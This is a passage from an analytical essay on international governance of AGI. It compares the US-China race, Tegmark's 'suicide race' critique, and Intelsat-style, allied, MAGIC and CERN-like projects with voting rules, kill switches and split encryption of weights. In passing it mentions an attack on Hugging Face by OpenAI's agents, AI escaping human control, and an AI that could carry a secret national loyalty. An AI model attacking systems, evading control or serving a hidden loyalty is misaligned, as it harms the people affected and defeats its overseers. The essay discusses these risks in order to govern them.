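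American companies have nine times as many chips as their Chinese rivals but are only about three to eight months ahead. Anthropic blames smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation, and thinks governments could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 by dealing with all three. Nobody has tested that forecast, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

Part of the explanation may be that the chips are divided among several American companies. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power, which implies that the largest company has roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total. If China pooled all its chips and the US did not, the leading American project would have about twice as much computing power as the Chinese one. Parrack considers this objection, but he also argues that chips will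 matter more as AI improves, because each one can run AI researchers or AI workers. If so, the American advantage in an intelligence explosion would be larger than the present gap between models suggests.

The size of the lead also limits how far Amodei can slow down. He wants an extra year or two for safety research, but under his own rule the Americans can slow down for only three to eight months if China keeps going. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow the full delay, so his safety plan depends either on chip controls working much better than they have so far or on China agreeing to slow down too. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, suggests that if Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, a US slowdown would slow them as well and preserve the lead, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The idea is more plausible for developers that mainly distil American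 models than for those that do their own research.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark thinks the entente strategy would fail even if the democracies built AGI first. He defines AGI as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues that if the West races to build it, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before anybody knows how to control it, so whoever builds it first will lose control of it and everyone will suffer. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because both sides would lose.

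He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have such a plan but kept it from competitors, because even a company that lost the race would want its rivals to control their AGI.

Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk. Regulators already expect this of nuclear reactors, for which he gives a maximum meltdown risk of 0.0001% a year. The US and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press the rest of the world to follow.

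Amodei's best reply, which he made in November, is that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold back the dangerous ones. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A comfortable lead gives developers time to be careful, which they would not have in a close race. This is a good argument for a lead if the leader uses the extra time for safety. It was much weaker in 2024, when the plan was to scale quickly, and Amodei conceded part of Tegmark's case when he called for a slowdown.

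The attack on Hugging Face supports Tegmark's doubts about control, but it also shows a difficulty with his alternative. OpenAI's agents were commercial AI systems of the kind he hoped would remain tools, so regulators would have to draw the line among products that companies already sell. His plan also works only if both governments believe AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thought it could manage the risk would be tempted to build AGI.

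One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was about which disaster is more likely. The reader guessed that Amodei sees a 5–25% chance of catastrophe from AI itself, but a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. If the entente would cut the chance of permanent authoritarianism from 60% to 30% and raise the chance of losing control of AI from 15% to 25%, someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad should support it. Tegmark would put the chance of losing control far higher, and a lead would be worthless to the democracies if they lost control to the AI.

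### From a better model to military power

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. The US might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard wants to know what one side could do to the other. If China could attack American weapons systems through their software, and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, China would have a serious advantage, which a higher place on a leaderboard would not give it.

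Politicians are no clearer. In September 2025 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the US needed a "metric for winning", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In March, Wang co-wrote the paper arguing that no state should try to monopolise superintelligence. These views are consistent only if winning means something well short of a decisive lead.

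Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, which could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. He thinks an opponent without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic accepts that better models are not enough, and that China could make up for weaker models by putting AI to use faster. It also warns that the word "race" can mislead, because it suggests a finish line that may not exist.

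The comparison with swordsmen depends on a lead longer than even Anthropic hopes for. Bauschard also points out that a leader must find the minerals, build the factories and train the units before it can use drones. Millions of brilliant engineers would speed up these steps but not eliminate them. Amodei's claim that a leader could dominate its rivals is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for drones, the example he chose in September.

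Bauschard also accuses Amodei of imagining "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution", because he warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the state that built it. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risk of misalignment, and could dominate democracies even if they avoided it. His claim in the same passage that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks is weaker, since he makes it in an essay prompted by OpenAI's failure to do so.

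### China's response

Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought the US was close to AGI. A larger lead could therefore provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors predict.

So far China has answered Amodei only in words. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, described his September essay as more evidence that America seeks "technological hegemony". The newspaper also quoted three Chinese researchers, including Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, and Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy. Xiao noted that China's open-source developers are Anthropic's commercial rivals. Xiang said that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation but is trying to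 slow China down and widen the American lead.

Xiang has found a real tension, because if both sides slow down equally, China stays behind, and Amodei is asking it to accept this from a country that openly wants military superiority. Amodei's side replies that a lead gives China a reason to negotiate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss AI guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The two governments were then preparing a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Chip controls have not prevented talks, but neither the protocol nor the hotline limits how capable a model either country may build, and a country that is behind has much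 more to lose from such a limit.

In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and do not aim at AGI. If he is right, China might give up a race to AGI more readily than Amodei expects. However, Chan noted that China's military and security agencies have long sought better AI, and they would probably notice if the US was about to gain a decisive lead.

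### If a member stops being democratic

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, accuses Amodei of a childlike view of the world in which "the democracies" fight "the autocracies". The criticism fits his 2024 plan better than his later ones, in which he ranks democracies second among the dangers. But his coalition still depends on its members, above all the US, staying democratic.

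Mowshowitz thinks the US is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also argues that powerful AI would weaken democracy even without a coup. Once a government no longer needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, voters could gradually lose control of it while elections continue.

The US does not yet meet the conditions that Amodei sets for others. As he points out, the government can still buy bulk data about Americans, and AI will make that data far more revealing. The Pentagon spent part of 2026 trying to make Anthropic drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Common Dreams praised the company for refusing, but asked whether Americans want their fundamental rights to depend on a technology company's terms of service. Amodei can answer that he wants Congress to write these limits into law, and that Anthropic risked a lot of business to defend them.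 But the Pentagon quickly reached a deal with OpenAI instead.

Amodei does not say who would decide that a member had broken the rules, or how the others would expel it. He says each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition could cut off a small member's chip supply. US allies could withhold Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips, making it hard for the US to build new data centres. But its existing data centres would keep running, and during an intelligence explosion those might be enough. The allies would also face a US military that they had helped make superior.

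## A project owned by allied governments: the Intelsat model

Allies that owned part of the project that builds AGI would have more to bargain with than their chips. The closest precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The US led Intelsat and could have paid for it almost alone, but it let other governments own shares and vote from the start.

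### How the US lost control of Intelsat

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race, and they suggested a moon landing and a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US was already ahead in communications satellites and hoped that bringing them to developing countries would keep those countries from turning communist. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building its planned private system, which would mainly have served rich countries.

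Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to represent the US, and in August 1964 the first governments signed an interim agreement. The US did not need its partners' money. The agreement put the cost of the satellites at $200 million, and COMSAT had just raised about $196 million by selling shares, according to COMSAT's anniversary history (1978).

Each member had votes in proportion to its investment. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists shares of 61% for the US, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and smaller amounts for 15 others. The US could win an ordinary vote alone. On 14 important matters, such as budgets and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia, the other non-European members, had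 only 8.5 between them, so the US needed the support of at least one European country.

If the members could not agree within 60 days, the extra votes required for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay the US but not stop it if those three took its side. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, so the US share could not fall below about 50.6%. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

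In return for this control, the US promised to renegotiate. The members aimed to have permanent arrangements in force by January 1970, but these did not take effect until February 1973. By the time of the negotiations Intelsat had nearly 70 members, and they wanted an international organisation instead of an American-dominated one, as the American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled in an interview for COMSAT History.

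They largely got it. Under the INTELSAT (1971) agreement, no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Substantive decisions needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the US could still block the first route alone, but it needed three allies to block the second. COMSAT also lost its role as manager, though it kept a service contract until 1979. By 1996, Intelsat had 139 member countries and COMSAT's share of the investment had fallen to 19%, still the largest, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

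Intelsat worked well for both the US and its allies. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by July 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union set up a rival system in 1971, but it stayed small.

The US gave up control roughly on schedule, but the circumstances made that easy. Forethought points out that everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the US traded influence it would probably lose anyway for a free hand in the early years. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to make that trade, or to honour it later. Armed forces could also build their own separate satellites. Military uses of AGI would probably be harder to separate, because an AGI that runs a business well can probably also help plan a war.

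### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to AI in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the proposal that Forethought published in January 2026. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, more cheaply than even the experts. This definition is stricter than most authors' definitions.

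MacAskill and Hadshar argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first AGI project might end up governing the world, so MacAskill wants it to meet two conditions above all. It should have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. And no single country should end up in control of superintelligence.

Nine countries would found the project. Five already share secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, out of the founding group because he wants China to be able to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy in as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". The nine founders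 have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill admits this is unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, though the draft treaty would allow it under licence. Anyone in a member country who wants to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. That limit is about 2.5 times the largest training run known in July 2025, going by Berg and Ho's figures, so frontier companies may have passed it already. The project could raise or lower the limit.

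The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models, and it would own the results. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, even though the plan is meant to gain time. MacAskill argues that time is most valuable late in the process, when AI can do much of the safety research. He would accept an earlier AGI if the developers could then pause and resume development as they chose.

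Governments and companies would finance all this by buying equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A non-member is in good standing if it has not trained large models without permission or attacked a member, for example by hacking it. It gets access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing are shut out of all AI-related trade.

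The 10% is free, with half split equally between countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would own about 0.08% of the project. That share could be worth a great deal if AGI transformed the world economy, but it would give the country little influence.

### Working out the votes

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US would make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company to hire, what limits to set on the AI's values, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whom to exclude, how to enforce the rules, and any change to the treaty.

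The US could block any major decision, because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, since that would leave only five in favour. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, the four chip countries could block the US with 7.5% of the equity. To pass a major decision, the US would need the support of five other founders, so the other four Five Eyes countries would not be enough.

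The two-thirds rule for votes is much weaker than it looks because companies can own equity but cannot vote. The more equity they buy, the larger the US share of the votes. That share also depends on whether non-members in good standing can vote. MacAskill ties votes to equity, which suggests that they can, but he lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

| Who buys the last 23% | Do the holders of the 10% vote? | US share of votes | Two-thirds without help? |
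|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | Yes |

Because the project would sell the 23% in stages, the US would probably begin with two-thirds of the votes, and it could keep that majority if most of the buyers were companies. If the 10% carried no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points for the US to have two-thirds by itself.

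Only the rule that six founders must agree would then protect the allies. MacAskill includes this rule in the main proposal, but the draft treaty that Forethought published with it requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is presumably an oversight, but if governments signed the draft as it stands, the US could rewrite the treaty by itself from the first day.

Even with the founders' rule, the US would keep control of some of the most important decisions. The list of major decisions leaves out starting a training run and using a new model inside the project to do AI research, the decisions that would start an intelligence explosion. The project's safety policy, which also needs two-thirds of the votes, could cover both, but the US could act alone on anything the policy didn't cover. Because enforcement is a major decision, the US could also veto any attempt to enforce the rules against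 itself.

### Could the safeguards hold the US back?

Voting rules restrain the US only as long as it follows them. MacAskill worries that the US might seize the project's data centres once AGI exists. He proposes putting half of the computing power outside the US, giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres, and encrypting the model weights so that no country can decrypt them alone.

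The kill switches would give New Zealand as much power to stop the project as the US has. This is a strong check but also a weakness, because a foreign government could bribe, threaten or hack whichever founder was most vulnerable. If each of the nine founders had an independent 5% chance of using its switch for a bad reason in a given year, there would be a 37% chance that at least one did. A needless shutdown is far better than a dictatorship, but the US would not welcome a shutdown during a race with China.

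In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept the switches and offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the US would keep the other half. Since the project's training runs would be three to ten times larger than they would otherwise have been, that half could still support runs 1.5 to 5 times larger. The allies would have hurt the US, but it would still be better equipped than if it had never joined.

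For the weights, MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project encrypts the weights and splits the key into nine pieces, so that any six founders can recover it and any five learn nothing. It does this by picking a random curve:

*y* = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the curve and find the key, which is the value of *y* when *x* is zero. With only five points, a suitable curve exists for every possible key, so five founders cannot rule out any key.

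The mathematics is sound, but it protects a model only in storage. To run the model, a data centre has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. During an intelligence explosion the best model would be running all the time, with at least half of the computing done on American soil. Hardware that hides the weights from its operator might prevent copying, and MacAskill does say that the founders should split the weights only if it is technically feasible.

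How much the allies could achieve would depend on details like these. If the US failed to copy the weights and the switches permanently ruined its chips, it would struggle to replace them without Dutch machines and Japanese or German parts. If the switches only cut the power, American engineers could restore it. If American soldiers reached the switches first, the allies would have to fall back on destroying their own half. The safeguards could probably delay a US government that wanted to take over, but they seem unlikely to stop one that had prepared carefully.

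The treaty also includes a check that doesn't depend on who guards the buildings. Six founders would have to approve the limits on the AI's values, and MacAskill wants those limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. An AI that actually had such values might refuse to help with a seizure. But an American company would probably train the AI, so the other founders would need to be sure that nobody had given it a secret loyalty.

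Like Intelsat, the project would begin under interim rules. Its members would have to replace those rules within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members missed their own target by three years, and the delay did little harm. But five years after AGI, the US might no longer need anything its partners could offer.

### Why governments might join

MacAskill argues that the US would gain more than money from sharing the project with allies. It would get priority access to advanced chips, and suppliers might even agree not to sell the best ones to anyone else. Foreign researchers would be less nervous about helping, and American ones might be too, especially if they disliked the president.

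The allies could also put pressure on the US. They could withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or start their own project, as European countries once founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before they approach the US. European governments also negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, and considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. Allies have a stronger position in AI because the US depends on them for chips in a way it never did for satellites.

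Many of these threats sound far-fetched today, as MacAskill admits, but he expects governments to behave differently once they believe that AGI is close and that whoever lacks it may lose all power. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the US would be giving up so little. That argument works for the voting shares but not for effective safeguards, because kill switches that worked would take away the US government's final say over its most important technology. The allies can probably get terms that require little of the US, or terms that would restrain it in a crisis, but it is hard to see how they would get both.

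American leaders' beliefs about AI also matter. If they think AI will be about as important as electricity, they will care mostly about sharing the cost, and the allies will have little reason to make extreme threats. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will give up far more for a secure lead. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that the second would make a project more likely. He does not discuss the fact that leaders who expect an explosion will also see most clearly what they would gain by keeping AGI for themselves.

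Other countries have a simpler reason to join. If the US would otherwise build AGI alone, joining gives them some say and some of the profits instead of none.

MacAskill has become less confident in the idea since first writing about it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. He also worries that a joint project would be bureaucratic, make worse decisions, and concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. He still tentatively considers it the best feasible option, but does not plan to work on it further.

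### Belfield's American-led partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a coalition that would require less of the US, which he calls a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. The US, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies would share the cost of ever larger training runs on the way to AGI. He models it on the F-35 fighter, which the US developed with a lead contractor and several allies. The allies got limited access, and the US got the aircraft's advanced capabilities first. He notes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

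He ranks three kinds of project by seven criteria, with 1 as the best:

| Criterion | Company | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: thieves cannot take the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it deploys only models that it has shown to be safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it does not cause harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
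| Peaceful: it does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse: its owner will not use it to dominate others | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible: it could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project comes first on five of the seven criteria. Companies do badly on safety because they face commercial pressure and would not suffer all the harm that their risks could cause. A national project could impose the strictest security but would frighten other states the most. An allied project would have a clearer lead than either, which would give it more time to be careful.

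But the rankings don't show how large the gaps are, and feasibility differs from the other criteria because a project has to happen before it can have any of the other virtues. Belfield calls this a contribution to the debate and does not try to settle it.

His allied project also scores well partly because several governments would make the decisions, but he expects the US to make them. He thinks the US would reject any voting system that could end in deadlock or let the allies outvote it. The US would consult the allies and host the computers, and American agencies would run security. This design is close to a national project with foreign investors, so its first place for preventing misuse seems too high.

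Belfield answers that the allies could still complain and, in the end, leave. They would expect to see evidence before the US took a major step, and an American leader could not easily plan a surprise attack on China without some of them finding out. The project could also share parts of that evidence with China, such as edited safety assessments, to show that it was not preparing an attack. This is an advantage over a secret national project.

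But leaving, like withholding chips, would come too late once the data centres were full. Belfield himself cites the discouraging precedent of the Manhattan Project. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no part in its decisions, and they could not get access to the bomb after the war.

He and MacAskill differ on several practical points:

- Location: MacAskill would put half the computing power outside the US. Belfield prefers a single site, because spreading the work makes it slower, more expensive and harder to secure. In one experiment, a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across scattered computers.
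- Membership: Belfield would include Taiwan and exclude China, because he considers the risk of Chinese spying unacceptable. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make room for China.
- Private developers: MacAskill would restrict them by treaty. Belfield would bring them in gradually by selling the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else.

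Belfield would also start smaller. The partners would order chips for a pilot project, train one frontier model, and invest in a larger run only if the first went well. They would absorb private projects later, and negotiate inspections with rivals last. This gives the allies several chances to see how the US treats them before they depend on it completely, but the process takes years, and they may not have that long.

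Belfield pairs the partnership with three other measures. Each country would require its developers to assess the risks of large training runs, secure their models and submit to outside tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants, would check that countries enforced these rules, and could inspect the partnership too. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks the ban could work because few companies make these chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the sensitive goods used in nuclear programmes have between six and 59.

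The chip agreement could supply a safeguard that MacAskill's plan lacks. Belfield describes chips that begin a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. An American government that captured the data centre could not train the next model unless its engineers found a way around the lock. Such chips would take years to develop, and the partners would have to install them before anyone had a decisive lead.

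Belfield expected his agency to grow out of joint testing by government safety institutes. Britain and the US did some of this testing in 2026, when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, and the US later briefed Britain on the weaknesses in encryption. This cooperation gave Britain information, but no share in an American model and no vote on its use. The June export order on Fable made no exception for British users.

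## A single global project: the Baruch Plan, CERN and MAGIC

Belfield's partnership would exclude China, which would probably keep racing. A global project would include rivals as well as allies, so in principle no rival would be left to race against. The United States proposed something like this for nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

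In March 1946 a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote a plan for the State Department. They did not believe that inspectors alone could police national nuclear programmes. They wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the raw material for bombs and do all the dangerous work itself, including research on weapons. Countries could still run power plants under licence. This would make cheating easy to recognise, because a government that possessed an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

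The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN in June. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted no country to be able to veto it. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

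Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, with or without a UN vote.

The two sides also disagreed about who should disarm first, and this was much harder to settle. Baruch's plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the US would give up its bombs only at the end. Wallace compared this to asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the US could leave halfway through and lose very little. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the US would disarm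 before anyone could check that the Soviets were not building a bomb.

In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and foreign inspectors could have found targets for a preventive strike. Many American officials thought their monopoly gave them leverage and would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946 the US government had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

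*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, presents the Baruch Plan as an alternative to decades of nuclear close calls. Given what historians know about Stalin, that is probably too hopeful. But Zaidi and Dafoe list a few circumstances that might have made agreement possible, including rough equality between the two powers. An American lead of three to eight months in AI is much closer to equality than the monopoly on the bomb was, so a bargain may be easier now than it would be after an intelligence explosion.

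In other ways AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are less obvious than those of a bomb. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, it gains little from more warheads, but there is no known point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a similar monopoly for AI. Only MAGIC could train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit was strict even in 2023. By Berg and Ho's figures, GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computing power, and the largest run known by July 2025 took about 400 times as much. The proposal would not affect narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

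Member states would order cloud providers to refuse larger training runs. Later they would also track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that it could prove safe. It would build more capable models only if it found such designs, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would accept constant monitoring and face prison for leaking secrets. The site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore.

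All members would share the benefits. The first would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, because sharing them with one more country would cost MAGIC almost nothing. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose AI, members would also share the profits.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A monopoly might slow safety research, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Some safety research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, anyone who learned the method could apply it to a large one. MAGIC would therefore check its research before sharing it, even with members.

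The MAGIC paper does not discuss whether governments would agree to its plan, and it gives no voting rules. It suggests that the US and a few other countries could ban large training runs at home and then turn those bans into a treaty. That was more plausible when nearly all frontier development happened in those countries. Chinese developers are now only months behind, so China would have to join at or near the start.

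### From a joint laboratory to a ban

Later plans have put more weight on the ban. *Taking control* (2023) still proposed making MAGIC the world's only AGI project, protected by a global cap on computing power. Under *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024, countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing, and only then turn to powerful AI that people can control.

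One LessWrong reader argued that limits on large data centres would not stop developers from finding better algorithms. Another noted that the plan restricts AI systems from improving other AI systems, and that its definition seemed to cover nearly every useful system, including ChatGPT.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could impose sanctions on countries that tried to build it. If nothing else worked, the treaty would recognise a right to carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against the facilities involved. This is close to the swift punishment in Baruch's plan, and a nuclear power is no more likely to accept it now than Stalin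 was.

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal and now heads ControlAI, has also made a ban his main demand. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If nobody can control superintelligence, it would be as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company, so it makes sense to ban it everywhere. But governments would have less to gain from joining a ban than from joining MAGIC, which offered them a share in something valuable. A ban mainly offers safety, which they will value only if they believe in the danger.

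Some plans still include a joint developer. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would sort AI by risk. Countries would license higher-risk systems under common standards, only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk ones, and nobody could build systems of extreme risk until adequate safeguards existed.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and people use its name for at least three different proposals.

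A shared research centre would give scientists and smaller companies computing power that they could not afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a plan for large AI data centres in Europe to CERN in this sense in 2025. Such a centre might help Europe catch up, but it would add a competitor to the race. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a plan for a coalition of countries other than the US and China, would also add one.

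A safety laboratory would bring researchers together to study how to control and test AI, while companies kept building frontier models. This is the easiest version to set up, because no company has to stop doing anything. The laboratory would depend on the companies for access to their best models, and its discoveries would help only if the companies used them.

A single global project would settle who holds a decisive lead only if it were a monopoly developer, such as MAGIC. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes something close to this, with countries and companies pooling their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. But pooling resources does not by itself stop others from competing, so governments would also need to ban competing projects.

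### What CERN and ITER show

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now runs on a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Its members approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994. The collider first ran in 2008, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. It cost roughly 5 billion francs. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about a hundred times that in a single year. A global AI project would therefore need far more money than governments have ever put into joint science, unless it took over the companies' data centres.

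ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a better test of whether rivals can work together. Its members are the European Union, the US, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a joint fusion project to President Reagan in 1985, and the members signed their agreement in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and a schedule announced in 2024 puts the main fusion experiments in 2039.

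ITER's members caused some of the delay by contributing mostly parts instead of cash. This gave each country's industry useful experience, but the parts had to fit together. Fusion is also very difficult, and an AI project that scaled up methods that already worked would probably move faster once it was set up. The negotiations may be the more worrying precedent. If governments took half as long to agree on an AI project as they did on ITER, talks that began now would end in 2037.

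Joint scientific projects can survive very bad relations between their members. Russia remained in ITER after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, although CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. But neither organisation makes anything that would let one member dominate the others. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. MAGIC would have to keep its most important results secret, as the Manhattan Project did.

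Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as examples of control through concentrated resources, since no single country could easily copy ITER. But private companies had no commercial reason to build giant colliders, so nobody had to forbid them. MAGIC, by contrast, would have to stop some of the world's richest companies from doing their most important work.

### The global bodies that exist

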